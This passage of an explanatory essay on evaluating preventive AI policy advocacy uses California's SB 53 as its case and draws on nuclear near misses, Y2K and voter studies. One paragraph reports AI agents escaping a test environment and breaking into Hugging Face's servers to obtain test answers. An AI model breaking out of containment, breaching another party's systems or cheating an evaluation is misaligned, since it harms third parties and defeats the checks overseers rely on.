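# Evaluating AI policy work that aims to prevent harm

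## What does it mean for policy work to succeed by preventing something?

Preventive policy work is research, advice, lobbying or campaigning that aims to make a future harm less likely or less severe. Funders pay for it in nuclear arms control, public health and, more recently, artificial intelligence. When it succeeds, there is often little to see, which may also be true when it achieves nothing. Evaluators therefore have to find ways to distinguish the two.

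One example is Encode, a small American advocacy team that warns that AI could enable bioweapons or escape human control. Part of its work was helping to get a safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who blow the whistle. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems.

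Encode lists the law among its wins, and in one sense the work has succeeded. But the group wanted the law in order to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can say when that catastrophe would occur without the law, or whether it would occur at all.

### Disasters that do not happen and policies that do not pass

A non-event is a harmful outcome that does not occur. It can be a disaster, like those SB 53 aims to prevent, or a damaging policy that nobody adopts. Encode has worked to prevent both. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, an example of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Encode says it built the coalition that defeated the plan. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) records that Congress removed the provision from a budget bill before the bill passed the Senate.

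The moratorium had a text, backers and a moment when it was dropped from the bill, so there is no need to argue that the threat existed, as there is with a disaster that never happened. Work to stop a harmful policy or protect an existing one is called defensive advocacy. It has its own difficulties, including that a blocked bill can come back. Its value can also depend on whether other policies prevent harm. If the point of stopping the moratorium was to keep people safe, stopping it did some good only if the state laws it would have overridden do some good. Any doubt about whether a law like SB 53 lowers the risk of a disaster is therefore also a doubt about the value of stopping the moratorium.

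### From a letter to a level of risk

Several steps separate an advocate's work from any change in the chance of a catastrophe. Encode acts, a policymaker decides, a rule takes effect, companies change what they do (or don't), and the level of risk changes. An evaluator can observe much of what happens early in this chain but almost nothing at the end.

An advocacy group's activity is easy to document. Encode was a formal sponsor of SB 53, meaning an outside group that backs a bill and works for its passage. Its *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) dates from five days before the signing. The letter proves that Encode worked to pass the bill, but not that the letter influenced anyone.

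The policymaker's decision is also on the public record, though the reasons for it mostly are not. A California State Assembly bill analysis shows that late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Encode said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. A count of laws passed would not distinguish the weakened bill from the stronger earlier version.

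Anyone can read the rule once it is in force, which Forkast dates to 1 January 2026, but it is harder to see how it operates. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. However, the text from the California Legislature exempts incident reports and risk assessments from the state's public records law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted a tougher federal standard, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

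Companies' safety plans are public, but a published plan is not by itself evidence that SB 53 changed a company's behaviour, because many companies already had one. Developers have published such frameworks voluntarily since 2023 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A change in the frameworks' content would be better evidence, and there is a baseline for measuring it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A sharp rise under the law would be some evidence of an effect, although the researchers caution that written commitments may not match what a company does.

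In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their closed environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test. An official from California's emergency office told legislators in August that the episode "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain how that could be in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories of critical incident require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. All of those conditions must hold, and Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether they did.

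SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. But the public first learned about the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena recount. Still, in November 2026 a state report proposed mandatory safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the report as building on the existing framework. SB 53 may have been a useful first step towards these proposals, or the summer's incidents may have been enough to prompt them without it.

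There is no direct measure of the level of risk. The most serious incidents in the statute involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Such events are rare anyway, so a year without one is weak evidence about how high the risk is.

### Counterfactual, attribution, contribution, theory of change

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the work being evaluated. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) gives three ways to estimate it: a control group, a comparison group or a hypothetical reconstruction. Only reconstruction is suitable for California's law, because there is no second California to use as a control and other states make a poor comparison. New York and Illinois followed California's example with similar laws, and Encode lobbied for those too.

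People readily make claims about what would have happened under a different policy. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the Hugging Face break-in, Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered it, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto lost very roughly two years of progress in state AI policy. They may be right, but Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and nobody can check what would have happened if Newsom had signed it.

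There are several reasons to think SB 53 might have passed without Encode. The bill had two other sponsors, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, supported it. The governor had convened his own expert group on frontier AI, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits that group's recommendations for the provisions he added in July 2025. A governor who has asked for expert advice may well sign a bill that follows it, regardless of who else supports the bill.

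Attribution means saying how much of an outcome one actor caused. When there are several actors, it can go wrong even if the facts are clear. Suppose SB 53 needed all three sponsors. The bill would have failed without any one of them, so each can claim full credit for the law, and the claims add up to 300%. Now suppose any two sponsors would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, although the sponsors plainly helped pass the law. Claiming contribution is more modest, because it requires showing only that an actor was one real cause among several, without giving an exact share. For Encode, that would mean showing, say, that a particular clause or vote came about partly through its work.

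A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which activities should lead to the final goal. Encode's might be that a reporting law gives the state early news of dangerous incidents, and the state uses the news to act before something worse happens. Events in July 2026 could cast doubt on one of these steps. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) sketches a general theory of change for policy campaigns. Advocates map supporters and opponents, recruit allies, build public and political will and find a champion in office. Policymakers then adopt the measure and administrators carry it out. The sketch depends on assumptions that a campaign can easily leave unexamined, including that political leaders answer in some way to the public and that the policy is well designed. The review analysed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy and found no theory-based evaluations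 of policy campaigns, only of efforts to change how individuals or groups behave.

### Six shapes of impact

A theory of change still leaves open what the outcome should look like on a graph. Liz Ruedy, then director of evaluation and learning at Democracy Fund, an American foundation, thought most people picture impact in only one way, with things improving over time and improving faster with the programme than without it. Democracy Fund's *Six Models for Understanding Impact* (2018) sets out her alternatives.

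| Model | Path without the work | Path with the work | Ruedy's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | Stays level | Rises, slowly or fast | A drive to raise voter turnout |
| Proactive | Rises already | Reaches the same point sooner | A public awareness campaign |
| Opportunistic | Stays roughly level | Stays level until an opening appears, then jumps | Advocacy that lays the ground for a trigger event |
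| Stabilizing | Keeps declining | Holds level | Protection of civil liberties |
| Preventative | Level, with a sudden fall if a crisis comes | Stays level | Crisis communications |
| Palliative | Falls towards collapse | Falls more slowly | Financial support for a struggling organisation |

Palliative work can look harmful. Suppose a system scores 100 today and would fall to 20 without a programme, but falls to 50 with it. Anyone who compares before with after records a loss of 50 and may blame the programme. Its real effect is a gain of 30, but seeing that requires a comparison with the score of 20, which nobody observed. AI safety laws could easily be in this position, because if more capable models increase the danger every year, a good law might only slow the rise.

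Preventive work can look useless. If no crisis was going to happen, outcomes are the same with or without the work, so even perfect knowledge of the counterfactual would show no effect. The work was still valuable as protection against a crisis that might have come, much like insurance on a house that doesn't burn down. Other preventive work stops a crisis from happening. It does change the outcome, but an outside observer sees only that no crisis came and can't tell whether the work or luck was the reason.

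Which model fits Encode's work depends on the outcome being measured. Measured by the number of states with a frontier AI safety law, the work looks transformative, because that number has gone from zero to one to three. On the former OpenAI employee's account of two lost years, SB 1047 was proactive, since it would have led to much the same result sooner. The fight against the moratorium was stabilizing, because success meant that states kept a power they already had. Measured by the chance of a catastrophe, Encode's work is preventative, or palliative if the danger is growing regardless.

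A team can abuse this scheme by choosing its label after the fact, calling itself preventative if its line is flat or palliative if it is falling. Ruedy acknowledges that it may be hard to prove which model a system is following. A label is much more credible if the team picks it before the results come in.

### Which work leaves evidence

In her past evaluations, Ruedy could point to new laws and higher turnout, but she had struggled to find evidence that anyone had held government overreach in check. She gives her explanation in Democracy Fund's *When the Evidence Isn't Evident* (2019). A programme can address an immediate threat or opportunity or one that develops over years, and it can try to disrupt a system or make it more resilient. Disruption leaves better evidence because it is easier to work out why something changed than why it stayed the same. Short-term work leaves better evidence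 because any results appear during the period under study.

Transformative and proactive work that exploits a sudden opening leaves the clearest evidence. Palliative and preventative work for the long-run resilience of a system leaves the least clear evidence, and Ruedy also puts slow, incremental transformation in this group. Defence against an immediate threat leaves some evidence, though threats that never developed may leave none. For opportunistic work, the evidence depends on whether the breakthrough comes in time for the evaluator to see it.

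This rests on one evaluator's experience, not a count of evaluations, but it fits the SB 53 case uncomfortably well. The protection the law should bring is slow and mostly invisible, unlike its signing, so an organisation that reports only what it can demonstrate will end up reporting laws passed rather than harm prevented. Ruedy did not want this difficulty to excuse programmes that achieve nothing or funders who avoid the hard problems. She proposed asking what evidence a funder needs to be confident in its strategic choices. That is a lower standard than proof of impact, and a preventive programme has some hope of meeting it.

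Her models have since been used outside democracy work. In 2026 the International Budget Partnership described how independent evaluators had applied them to its support for groups in 15 countries that press their governments for more open budgets. Bond's *Six pathways to creating change* reports that "stabilizing" or "opportunistic" described the work in many of those countries more accurately than "transformative". The evaluators observed five of the six pathways, but could identify the sixth, preventative, only as an element of broader strategies. The groups may have done little preventative work. On Ruedy's account, though, the evaluators could have found much the same result if the groups had done a great deal of it and no crisis had occurred to reveal it.

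## How much does a year without a disaster reveal?

A year without a rare disaster is weak evidence that preventive work is effective, because such a year is only slightly more likely if the work is effective than if it isn't.

Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is 2% if a programme achieves nothing and 1% if it works. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.98^10, or 81.7%, if the programme achieves nothing, and 0.99^10, or 90.4%, if it works. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.11, which measures how strongly the ten years without a catastrophe favour the claim that the programme works.

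Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this likelihood ratio. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the programme works, meaning that it halves the risk of catastrophe, has odds of 1 to 1. After ten quiet years the odds are 1.11 to 1, a probability of about 52.5%. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, would take about 290 quiet years (ln 19 divided by ln(0.99/0.98)), with the risks unchanged throughout.

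A year with a disaster is stronger evidence than a quiet year. Its likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, which would lower the evaluator's confidence that the programme works from 50% to 33%. It would take about 68 quiet years to bring that confidence back to 50%. Even then, the disaster would be far from proof of failure, since a programme that works still leaves a 1% risk every year.

When risks are small, the likelihood ratio of a quiet period is about e^d, where d is the average number of disasters the programme would prevent over that period if it works. If a working programme cuts the annual risk by one percentage point, d is 0.1 after ten years. Raising the probability that the programme works from 50% to 95% requires a d of about 3, so the quiet period has to be long enough for a working programme to prevent about three disasters on average.

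### Harms that happen often

By the same arithmetic, one year can reveal much more about work on frequent harms. Suppose a city expects 20 serious incidents a year without a programme and 10 with it, and 10 occur the next year. If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of k incidents when the average is m is m^k × e^(−m) / k!. Ten incidents have a probability of 12.5% if the average is 10, and 0.58% if it is 20. The likelihood ratio is about 21.5, so this one year is stronger evidence than 290 years without a catastrophe, and raises the evaluator's confidence that the programme works from 50% to 95.6%.

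The example favours the programme because the 10 incidents are exactly what its supporters predicted. Fourteen incidents would give a ratio of only 1.3, and 15 would count slightly against the programme.

Real incidents also tend to cluster, because one faulty product or one hard winter can cause many of them. If the yearly count often swings between 10 and 30 anyway, a year with 10 is unremarkable, and the Poisson model greatly overstates the evidence. Changes in reporting can also mislead. For example, a law that requires companies to report AI incidents can raise the count while the harm falls.

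### What an empty record can rule out

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator knows the risk with and without the programme. An evaluator who lacks those figures can still work out which levels of risk a record without disasters rules out. The usual method is to find the annual risk at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For ten years without a disaster, that means solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p = 25.9%. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with an annual risk of up to about 26%, or more than one disaster every four years on average.

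If an event has not occurred in n trials and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. With ten years, the rule gives 30%, which is a little too high. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%. To say with the same confidence that the annual probability of a catastrophe is below 1%, a government would need 300 years without one.

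The 26% is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate for the sake of caution can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that one should use everything one knows about the risk before looking at the empty record. Trying to start from complete ignorance still requires choosing a starting point, because the standard ways to do it give different results. If every annual risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, ten quiet years imply an 8.3% risk for the next year. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, implies 4.5%. Someone who starts with an estimate of 2%, and gives it as much weight as 50 years of observation, ends up at 1.7% after the same ten years.

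### Was there anything to prevent?

A sceptic who says that nothing would have happened anyway is in effect claiming that the base rate (how often an event occurs in a given period or class of cases) is practically zero.

A decade without a disaster supports the view that there was never any danger slightly more than the view that the programme worked, so it is not proof of the programme's success. An example starts with three equally likely hypotheses: there was never any danger; there was a 2% annual risk and the programme halved it; or there was a 2% annual risk and the programme did nothing. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 100% under the first, 90.4% under the second and 81.7% under the third. After those ten years, Bayes' rule raises the probability that there was never any danger from 33.3% to 36.7%, while the probability that the programme halved a real risk barely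 changes, at 33.2%.

To answer the sceptic, supporters need evidence about the danger itself. They can look at what happened to people who took no precautions, or at what experts found when they inspected the supposedly dangerous systems beforehand. They can also look at near misses, which are events that could have led to serious harm but didn't, either because someone intervened or because of luck.

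### Near misses at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed system for learning from near misses. In 1978 a review group told it to make more use of operating data in assessing risk. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which estimates how close each incident came to damaging a reactor's core.

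According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the process begins with the event reports that plant operators must file. The Idaho National Laboratory checks these reports against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discards about 85%. An analyst reviews the rest. Sometimes a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to show that the risk was negligible, or NRC inspectors have already assessed it. The analyst also checks whether other equipment was out of service at the same time, because two minor failures can be dangerous together.

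The NRC analyzes the remaining events in detail. It has a computer model of each plant that lists the combinations of failures leading to core damage and the probability of each failure. The analyst changes the model to match the event by marking whatever failed as failed and leaving the other probabilities unchanged. The analyst also estimates whether the crew could have recovered the lost equipment or found another way to do its job, and colleagues review the result.

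If equipment was broken but nothing set off an emergency, the model calculates the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the equipment was out of action. If something did set off an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, it calculates the probability that core damage would follow. An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The threshold for a precursor can be higher for emergencies. The result for a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 was six in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, according to Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*.

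Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screening left 24, of which nine were precursors, and an inspection found a tenth, so a year without a meltdown still produced ten observations. An earlier edition of the programme description, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), lists every significant precursor found by then, including the four below.

| Plant and date | What happened | Estimated probability of core damage |
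|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, March 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables, and the reactor lost its emergency core cooling | 40% |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A pressure relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open | 0.1% |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Instruments lost power and wrongly showed enough water in a steam generator, which boiled dry | 30% |
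| Davis-Besse, February 2002 | Inspections found cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head, along with possible faults in emergency cooling | 0.6% (increase) |

The list contains at least 39 significant precursors from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one after that. This decline is much better evidence of falling risk than the absence of meltdowns. Assuming the true rate in the 1980s was 12 a decade, a count of three in the 1990s is about 50 times more likely if the rate had halved than if it had stayed the same. Some of the decline could come from changes in screening and modelling, and we can't tell from the count how much of it was due to the NRC's rules.

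More recent figures are harder to interpret. Hunter found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history, and no statistically significant rise in any category. The NRC takes this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. But two of the 74 events accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of danger. Precursors involving emergency diesel generators also tied their record, with 16 in three years. With so few events, a real trend may not be statistically significant.

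The method depends on the plant models and on what operators report. Until the end of 2017, some models did not include earthquakes, and analysts concentrated on failures that began inside the plant unless an outside hazard had caused the event. Yet the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan began with an earthquake and a tsunami. Operators usually don't have to report the failure of one unit in a system with several, so analysts can miss dangerous overlaps between failures, though inspection reports fill some of the gaps.

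A more basic objection is that precursors may not resemble the worst case. Analysts can score only the routes to disaster in their model, and a catastrophe might take another route. Three Mile Island is a partial counterexample, because its precursor did resemble the disaster. A relief valve stuck open in the March 1979 accident, as one had at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. But the Davis-Besse event's score of 0.1% is far below those of Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. A regulator who had ranked events by score would have put the most relevant warning near the bottom of the list of significant ones.

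Contained outbreaks are similar near misses in public health. The objection is more serious for AI incident reports, because nobody has a tested model of how an incident would grow into a catastrophe.

### The preparedness paradox and the year 2000

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation can look unnecessary, because when no disaster follows, people may conclude that there was never much to fear. A popular example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparing at around $300 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts it at nearly £400 billion, about twice as much. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite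 that was out of action for a few days, some problems at phone companies and minor trouble with a web browser.

The absence of a disaster doesn't by itself show whether the Y2K repairs prevented one. According to Quiggin's *Y2K*, "everyone claimed victory". The sceptics had predicted that nothing would happen, and supporters of the repairs said the repairs were the reason nothing did. But some countries and companies made far fewer repairs than others. If the repairs prevented a disaster, those that neglected them should have suffered one.

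Officials expected the Y2K bug to cause breakdowns abroad. In September 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was particularly concerned about China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Governments advised against travel to some countries and withdrew embassy staff. The breakdowns did not happen. *Y2K Aftermath*, the committee's final report, called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". This failed prediction is stronger evidence than any explanation that people came up with later.

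The Australian economist John Quiggin has made the fullest case against the spending on Y2K repairs. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he judged most of it "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". In a later blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he added that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and that none had serious problems. Anderson had offered some evidence before the event in *The Millennium Bug* (1999), which examined systems across the University of Cambridge, whose 150 or so departments and colleges resemble a wide range of small and medium-sized businesses. He published his reasons not to panic three weeks before the date, and complained that many organisations had spent a fortune on the problem but would not share what they found.

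Defenders of the repairs have several replies, and none of them quite works. The CFO points out that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe relied less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed, which is plausible but doesn't explain Italy well. The Conversation argues that software patches went out worldwide and protected people who had done nothing. If so, the unprepared countries were not a clean comparison, because they benefited from other people's work. But the same article explains that faults in embedded hardware could be fixed only by replacing it, so patches can't have saved those systems. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems. That might explain why small failures such as payroll errors went unreported, but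 embarrassed officials could hardly have hidden a national blackout.

Quiggin's evidence has gaps as well. A new financial year tests accounting software more than it tests power stations, and what happened at a university may not apply to air traffic control. Most likely, the fault was real and some repairs were necessary, but much of the money prevented very little. So Y2K is a weak example of the paradox. The paradox is a good reason not to treat a quiet outcome as proof of waste, but it doesn't make that outcome proof of success. Better studies at the time might have shown which repairs mattered, but Quiggin found the official evaluations "embarrassingly skimpy".

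### Do voters reward preparation?

If people undervalue disaster prevention, politicians have little reason to pursue it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by matching votes in about 3,100 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in the three years before each one. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Their model compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings in the vote and disaster damage.

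Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even the top of its 95% confidence interval was well below the effect of relief. This is evidence that voters reward preparedness little or not at all, not just a failure to find a reward.

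Federal spending on disaster preparedness seems to have been worthwhile. In the preferred estimate, a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. That amounts to an average of $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar within a single cycle, and about $15 over the life of the investment. The next project would probably return less than the average, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. Despite the high average return, the federal government spent much less on preparedness than on relief between 1985 and 2004, averaging $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

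Healy and Malhotra could measure prevented damage because natural disasters are common. Each of their observations covered one county before one election, and in 95% of them at least one event had caused $50,000 or more in damage. No such data exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

It is less clear that the preparedness paradox explains the voting. Healy and Malhotra suggested that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation, but they did not test this directly. They found that voters rewarded relief spending when it went to individuals, but not when it paid for things like clearing debris. People may simply like receiving money, and almost no preparedness spending reaches them that way. Voters were not just forgetting older projects, because spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. They were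 not just overlooking small projects either, because they also ignored large ones.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about preventing disasters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should put prevention before relief and 20% said the reverse. Respondents preferred prevention even after reading arguments for relief, and they favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. The samples were not random, and it is easy to support prevention in a survey. But they also found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

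The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents learn what a governor has spent, and voters learn from a ballot measure what they are paying for, but few people know how much their county received for flood control. Healy and Malhotra have one piece of evidence for this explanation. In the late 1990s the federal government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for Project Impact, a preparedness scheme that involved local businesses and community leaders and was much more visible than most. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 points more favourable in counties with these grants than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain that. The next administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The scheme was later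 credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

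## How can an evaluator tell whether advocates changed a decision?

The usual way to find out whether something works is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who receives a programme and who goes without. Advocacy rarely suits a trial, partly because there are too few decisions to study. Only three American states, for example, have a frontier AI safety law. If a campaign raised a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 40%, which would be a good result, a trial would need about 350 bills with a campaign and 350 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

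A researcher could instead randomise within a single campaign, by choosing which legislators receive a briefing. But legislators talk to each other, so the briefing would reach some of the comparison group. Opponents would respond to the campaign, and companies, officials and other advocates would be trying to influence the same legislators. At best, the trial would measure the effect of a briefing, which is a small part of a campaign. Researchers can sometimes build a comparison from a weighted average of similar places, called a synthetic control, as they have in tobacco policy. To do this, they need an outcome they can measure in many places over many years.

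Much advocacy also happens in private. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017), in *Refining advocacy assessment*, drew on five years of work with campaigns in poor, middle-income and rich countries, and concluded that most core activities are variations on "people talking". Often only two people are present and neither writes anything down. Organisations also tended to use all their tactics together, so evaluators could seldom separate the tactics' effects except by asking the people involved.

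*Clearing the Fog* (2016), from CECAN, a British centre that studies how to evaluate complex policies, recommends that evaluators establish whether a clearly defined process of change took place, rather than estimate a campaign's net effect. This is easier, but evaluators still have to judge whether the same evidence could have appeared without the advocate.

### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking whether the evidence fits that claim better than it fits rival explanations. The evaluator first writes down an exact claim, such as "the group's proposal led the bill's author to add a reporting deadline", and the rival explanations, such as the author having copied the deadline from another state. The evaluator then works out what they would expect to find in emails, drafts, diaries and memories if each explanation were true. Ideally they do this before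 looking at the evidence, since almost any document can seem to fit a favoured story afterwards.

An evaluator can use four kinds of test on the claim that advocates changed a decision. In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. Failing this test badly damages the claim, but passing it proves little. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, while not finding it weakens the claim only somewhat. Straw-in-the-wind evidence is slightly more likely to exist if the claim is true, and it never settles much. A doubly decisive test would confirm the claim if passed and refute it if failed, but BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, warns that such evidence is rarely available.

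Two probabilities distinguish the tests, as a hypothetical example with invented figures shows. A group wants a reporting deadline in a bill, and the bill that emerges has one. Before looking at the details, the evaluator puts the probability that the group mattered at 30%.

| Test | Evidence | Probability of the evidence if the group mattered | Probability if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
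|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The bill's author spoke at the group's conference | 60% | 45% | 36% | 24% |
| Hoop | The author's office had the group's proposal before drafting the clause | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | The group's distinctive wording appears in the bill | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | Complete drafting notes name the group as the source | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

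The arithmetic is the same as for quiet years. A 30% belief that the group mattered means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. The group's wording is eight times as likely to appear in the bill if the group mattered (40% divided by 5%), so finding it raises the odds to 3.43, a probability of about 77%. Now suppose the evaluator has only the hoop test, and the group fails it because the office received the proposal after drafting the clause. That failure is a tenth as likely if the group mattered (5% divided by 50%), so the odds fall to 0.043, a probability of about 4%.

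If the evaluator finds the wording and then learns that the proposal came too late, they should multiply the two ratios, which brings their belief that the group mattered to about 26%. Multiplying assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the group mattered, which is often false. For example, two news stories based on the same press release should count as one piece of evidence.

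The most important number in the example is the 5% chance that the phrase would have turned up without the group's help. If the phrase was circulating widely, that chance might be 20%, and finding the phrase would then raise belief to only 46%. So an evaluator should search for it in other states' bills, academic papers and other groups' letters. The group may even have copied it from an early draft of the bill. And if the phrase did come from the group, that shows only that the group influenced the text, not that the bill passed because of the group or that the clause does any good.

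These probabilities are guesses, but writing them down lets a critic dispute a particular figure. It also prevents some basic mistakes. Barbara Befani, who developed a Bayesian version of the method, recalled in a report for EBA (2021), a Swedish expert group on aid, that people at a training workshop tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns. Someone who confuses the two will treat a meeting with a senator as proof of influence, even though any active lobbyist would have had one.

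Evaluators may also gravitate towards evidence they would "love to see" and neglect evidence whose absence they would hate, as Befani observes in *Practical solutions to common problems*. They should look as hard for hoop tests (evidence that should exist if the claim is true) as for smoking guns (evidence that would strongly confirm it), because otherwise a claim can survive only because nobody tried to disprove it.

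A 2019 addendum to Collier (2011), a guide to process tracing, points out that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. California's expert group on frontier AI clearly influenced SB 53, but that is no evidence that the bill's sponsors didn't. The rival to "the advocates mattered" is "the advocates did not matter", and someone else's influence counts against the advocates only to the extent that it made their help unnecessary.

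### Contribution analysis

Process tracing is at its best on a single link in the chain, such as the path from a proposal to a clause. Contribution analysis takes in the whole theory of change. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, set out six steps for applying it to advocacy:

1. State the cause-and-effect question, for example whether the group helped to bring about the reporting deadline.
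2. Set out the theory of change, what could go wrong with it, and the rival explanations.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each step in the theory.
4. Write down the claim that this evidence supports, along with the challenges to it.
5. Look for more evidence, especially where the claim is weakest.
6. Revise the claim.

They add a seventh step, using the findings to improve the programme. The tests from process tracing fit naturally into the fifth step.

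Kane and colleagues call the sixth step "revise and strengthen the contribution story". That wording could encourage evaluators to use each round of evidence only to strengthen the story, which would make the exercise public relations. Evaluators have to be able to conclude that the group made no difference.

A good evaluation ends with a specific statement, such as "The group proposed the deadline, and the bill's author adopted it after two other offices had refused, although the governor's staff would probably have asked for some reporting rule anyway." A funder can learn from this what the group did, how it worked and how much might have happened regardless, and a critic can check it. "The group contributed to the law" is too vague, because it is true of almost everyone who did anything useful.

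Members of an advocacy organisation can decide what they want to achieve, but whether a legislator acted on their advice is a question of fact, and their agreement is poor evidence about it. An essay published by the European Evaluation Society (EES) sets a lower standard. It argues that the definition of success in advocacy depends greatly on consensus among an organisation's own members about when and what impact it has achieved.

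### A campaign to influence the Supreme Court

The evaluation theorist Michael Scriven's general elimination method works backwards from the outcome. The evaluator lists everything that could have caused it, looks for the evidence each possible cause would typically leave, and uses what they find to rule out causes until the most compelling explanation remains.

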